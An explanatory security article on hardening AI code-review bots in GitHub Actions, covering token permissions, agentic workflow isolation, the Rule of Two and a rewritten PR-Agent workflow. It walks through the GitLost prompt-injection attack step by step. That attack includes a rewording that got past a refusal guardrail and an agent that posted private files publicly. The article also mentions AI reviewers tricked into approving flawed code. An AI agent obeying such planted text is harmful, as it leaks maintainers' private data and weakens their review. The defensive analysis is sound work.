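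Some legitimate jobs also lost the ability to save files to the cache. They log a warning and continue, but to regain the lost speed, maintainers have to fill the cache from a trusted workflow. GitHub later added a `cache-mode` setting that lets maintainers restrict any workflow or job to the cache access it needs.

GitHub made workflow lockfiles generally available on October 28, 2026. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions that other actions load, and the run stops if the code doesn't match. Lockfiles would have protected projects in the scenario RyotaK described, where an attacker changes Claude Code Action and moves the `v1` tag to the altered code. But as with any pinned version, a project doesn't get a vendor's security fix until a maintainer accepts it.

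Two other plans would matter more to review bots. GitHub (2026) promised in its March 26, 2026 roadmap to let administrators tie secrets to a particular workflow or branch. A project could then reserve its release credentials for the release workflow, and an attacker who added a new workflow wouldn't receive them. GitHub aimed to release a preview within six months.

In its roadmap, GitHub also promised a firewall for its own runners, which otherwise allow any outgoing connection. The firewall sits outside the virtual machine, so even an intruder with full control of the runner can't switch it off. In a July summary of its changes, GitHub described a technical preview that only logged connections, which can help a maintainer discover that a credential was stolen but can't prevent the theft.

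Also on October 28, 2026, GitHub released a public preview of code scanning for AI applications, according to its changelog. Code scanning looks for faults in a program's source code, so it may help the developers of a review bot more than the maintainers who install one.

### The token's defaults

GitHub doesn't seem to have changed the default permissions of GITHUB_TOKEN since 2023, and older organisations still have to switch to the read-only default themselves. Houwing (2026) notes in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows* that many of the newer protections are also optional for existing organisations. The oldest projects, which often have the most users, may therefore have the weakest settings until somebody reviews them.

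In an update for early September 2026, GitHub made the token's permissions more precise by adding `vulnerability-alerts`, which lets a workflow read the project's warnings about vulnerable dependencies without any broader access. A review bot could use those warnings to judge a change. But if the bot also posts publicly, a stranger might get it to reveal which flaws the project hasn't fixed yet.

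### An agent that can only read

GitHub Agentic Workflows is an open-source framework for running agents such as Claude and Copilot in GitHub Actions. A maintainer describes the task in plain English in a Markdown file, and the framework converts it into an ordinary workflow file. GitHub made it generally available on its free and paid plans on October 28, 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

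The design divides the work between two jobs:

1. The agent's job reads the issue or pull request with a token that can't change anything.
2. When the agent wants to act, it writes down a request, such as a comment to post.
3. A second job compares the request with a short list of outputs that the maintainer has permitted. If the request is on the list, this job carries it out with its own write token.

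The agent never holds the write token, so planted text can't make it leak or misuse the token. At ambient-code, by contrast, the token in the reviewer's job could have changed the project's files. The framework also limits the agent's network connections to a list of permitted domains, which makes it harder to send data to an attacker's server. CodeRabbit's sandbox is looser because it lets some tools reach the public internet.

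Microsoft recommends the framework's design to people who build their own AI workflows. But InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the framework's protections don't cover write permissions a maintainer grants directly or jobs a maintainer adds.

### GitLost

In July 2026, before the general release, the security company Noma showed that an agent without write access could still do harm. Levi's *GitLost* describes an agentic workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent could read the issue's title and body, reply with a comment, and read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

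The attack went like this:

1. Levi opened an issue in a public repository. It looked like a routine request from a sales executive who had just met a customer.
2. An automation assigned the issue to someone, which started the agent.
3. The agent fetched the README file from the public repository and another from a private repository in the same organisation.
4. The agent's reply included the contents of both files, and the workflow posted it on the public issue.

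GitHub had guardrails against this kind of leak. Levi varied the request and found that adding one ordinary linking word led the model to rework its answer instead of refusing.

This was a demonstration on Noma's own repositories, and the stolen file was only a README. Levi says that an attacker would need no access or credentials, which is nearly right, since opening an issue requires just a free GitHub account. The attack depends more on the victim's configuration. A job's GITHUB_TOKEN covers only its own repository, so someone had presumably given this agent a second credential for the private ones.

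Separating the two jobs didn't prevent the leak, because comments were a permitted output. The second job could confirm that the agent had asked to post a comment, but it couldn't detect that part of the text came from a private file. Limits on outside domains didn't help either, since the data left through GitHub's own website.

Read-only access prevents an agent from damaging a repository, but it doesn't keep the contents secret. If the agent can also publish text, anyone who misleads it may be able to make it publish whatever it can read. The simplest remedy is to restrict the read access of an agent that answers strangers to the public repository it works on. The agent can then no longer check bug reports against internal plans or private code, which is less convenient for the maintainers.

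GitHub kept read-only access as the default when it released the framework in October. According to InfoQ, how well the protections work still depends on how each workflow is configured. An organisation that gives the agent a broad credential can therefore make a leak possible.

### The Rule of Two

Microsoft advises that an AI workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to make changes or communicate externally. This advice, which it calls the "Agents Rule of Two", is meant to prevent leaks like GitLost.

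Noma's agent had all three, since it read a stranger's issue, could open private repositories, and could comment in public. Read-only access stopped it from changing files but not from communicating, which the rule also covers.

Following the rule doesn't require predicting how an attacker will word a request. If one of the three is missing, planted text may still cause a nuisance, but it can't leak the project's secrets to an outsider. However, all three are useful, so following the rule means giving one up.

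### Rewriting the Qodo sample workflow

Qodo's sample workflow for PR-Agent broke the rule. Any human commenter could start the bot, which held a model key and a token that could change files, and it posted its answers in public. The version below removes the untrusted input. `IMAGE` and `DIGEST` stand for the bot's container image and its fingerprint.

```yaml
on:
  pull_request:
    types: [opened, reopened, ready_for_review]

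jobs:
  review:
    if: >-
      github.event.sender.type != 'Bot' &&
      github.event.pull_request.head.repo.full_name == github.repository
    runs-on: ubuntu-latest
    permissions:
      contents: read
      pull-requests: write
    steps:
      - uses: docker://IMAGE@sha256:DIGEST
        env:
          OPENAI_KEY: ${{ secrets.REVIEW_BOT_KEY }}
          GITHUB_TOKEN: ${{ secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN }}
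```

| Line in the sample | In the new version | What the change stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `issue_comment` trigger | Removed | Strangers starting the bot with a comment, as in Amiet's attack | Nobody can use `/ask` or other typed commands |
| Condition that excludes bots | Also requires a branch in the project's own repository | Reviews of forks, even if someone later switches to `pull_request_target` | Outside contributions get no automatic review |
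| `issues: write` | Removed | A thief editing or closing issues | The bot can't work on issues |
| `contents: write` | `contents: read` | A thief changing files or release downloads | The bot can't commit corrections or changelog entries |
| `pull-requests: write` | Unchanged | Nothing | Nothing, and the bot needs it to post |
| The action's main branch | A fixed image | A bad update running automatically | Maintainers have to install security fixes themselves |
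| The model key | A separate key for this workflow | A theft disrupting other services that use the same key | One more key to manage and monitor |

The first two changes give the most protection. Only people who can push to the repository can now start a review, and they could have reached its secrets anyway. The first change alone would have blocked Amiet's comment attack, even on a vulnerable version of PR-Agent.

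The remaining changes limit the damage if hostile text reaches the bot anyway, for example when a team member copies an outsider's code into a branch. The bot would then read that text while holding both credentials. The token could alter pull requests but not the project's files, and the team could cancel the model key without breaking anything else.

Losing reviews of outside contributions is a serious drawback for many open-source projects. GitHub accepted the same restriction for AI Scan, its own AI tool for finding vulnerabilities in pull requests, which doesn't run on pull requests from forks, according to GitHub's *AI Scan for pull requests generally available* (2026).

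A project that needs those reviews could restore the comment trigger and accept commands only from maintainers. The workflow would again have all three capabilities, but a maintainer would decide when to combine them. The maintainer might still miss hidden text, or the contributor might change the pull request after the command.

A better option for a public project is to split the work, as GitHub's framework does. The agent reads the stranger's pull request with a token limited to that public repository, and another job posts the review. The only secret the agent could then reveal is the model key, and a proxy of the kind Pai describes can keep that out of its reach. This setup is more complicated, and strangers can still influence what the review says.

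### Whether a bot's approval should count

Many projects require a set number of reviewers to approve a change before it can be merged. If a bot's approval counts, an attacker who can influence its review needs fewer human approvals. Amiet showed this on GitLab, where PR-Agent's account could supply one of the required approvals.

Houwing writes that in the early years of GitHub Actions, workflows could approve pull requests and their approvals satisfied the review requirement. In 2022, GitHub added a setting to prevent this but left approvals enabled by default so that existing workflows wouldn't break. The `pull-requests: write` permission in the rewritten workflow is safer in a repository where an administrator has turned such approvals off, as Datadog had done across its organisation.

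GitHub chose a stricter rule for Copilot's reviews. Its 2025 documentation said that Copilot always leaves a comment and never formally approves a change or requests changes. A comment doesn't count towards the required approvals or block a merge. AI Scan's results, which GitHub calls advisory, can't block a merge either.

Approval rules usually exist so that a second person looks at the change, and counting a bot's approval removes that person without replacing their independence. CodeRabbit's bot, for instance, will by default approve a pull request when its author asks it to. In experiments, researchers have also got AI reviewers to approve flawed code. There is still a case for counting a bot's approval when a project has only one active maintainer, and so may have no second reviewer, or when the change is a corrected typo, for which a bot's opinion may be enough.

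Letting a bot block a merge is less risky than letting it approve one. If the bot wrongly blocks a change, a maintainer loses some time and overrides it, whereas a wrong approval can put malicious code into a release. If an attacker tricks a bot that can only object into staying silent, the change still needs human approval. A project could reasonably require the bot's review to finish before a merge and let serious findings hold the change, but count only human approvals.
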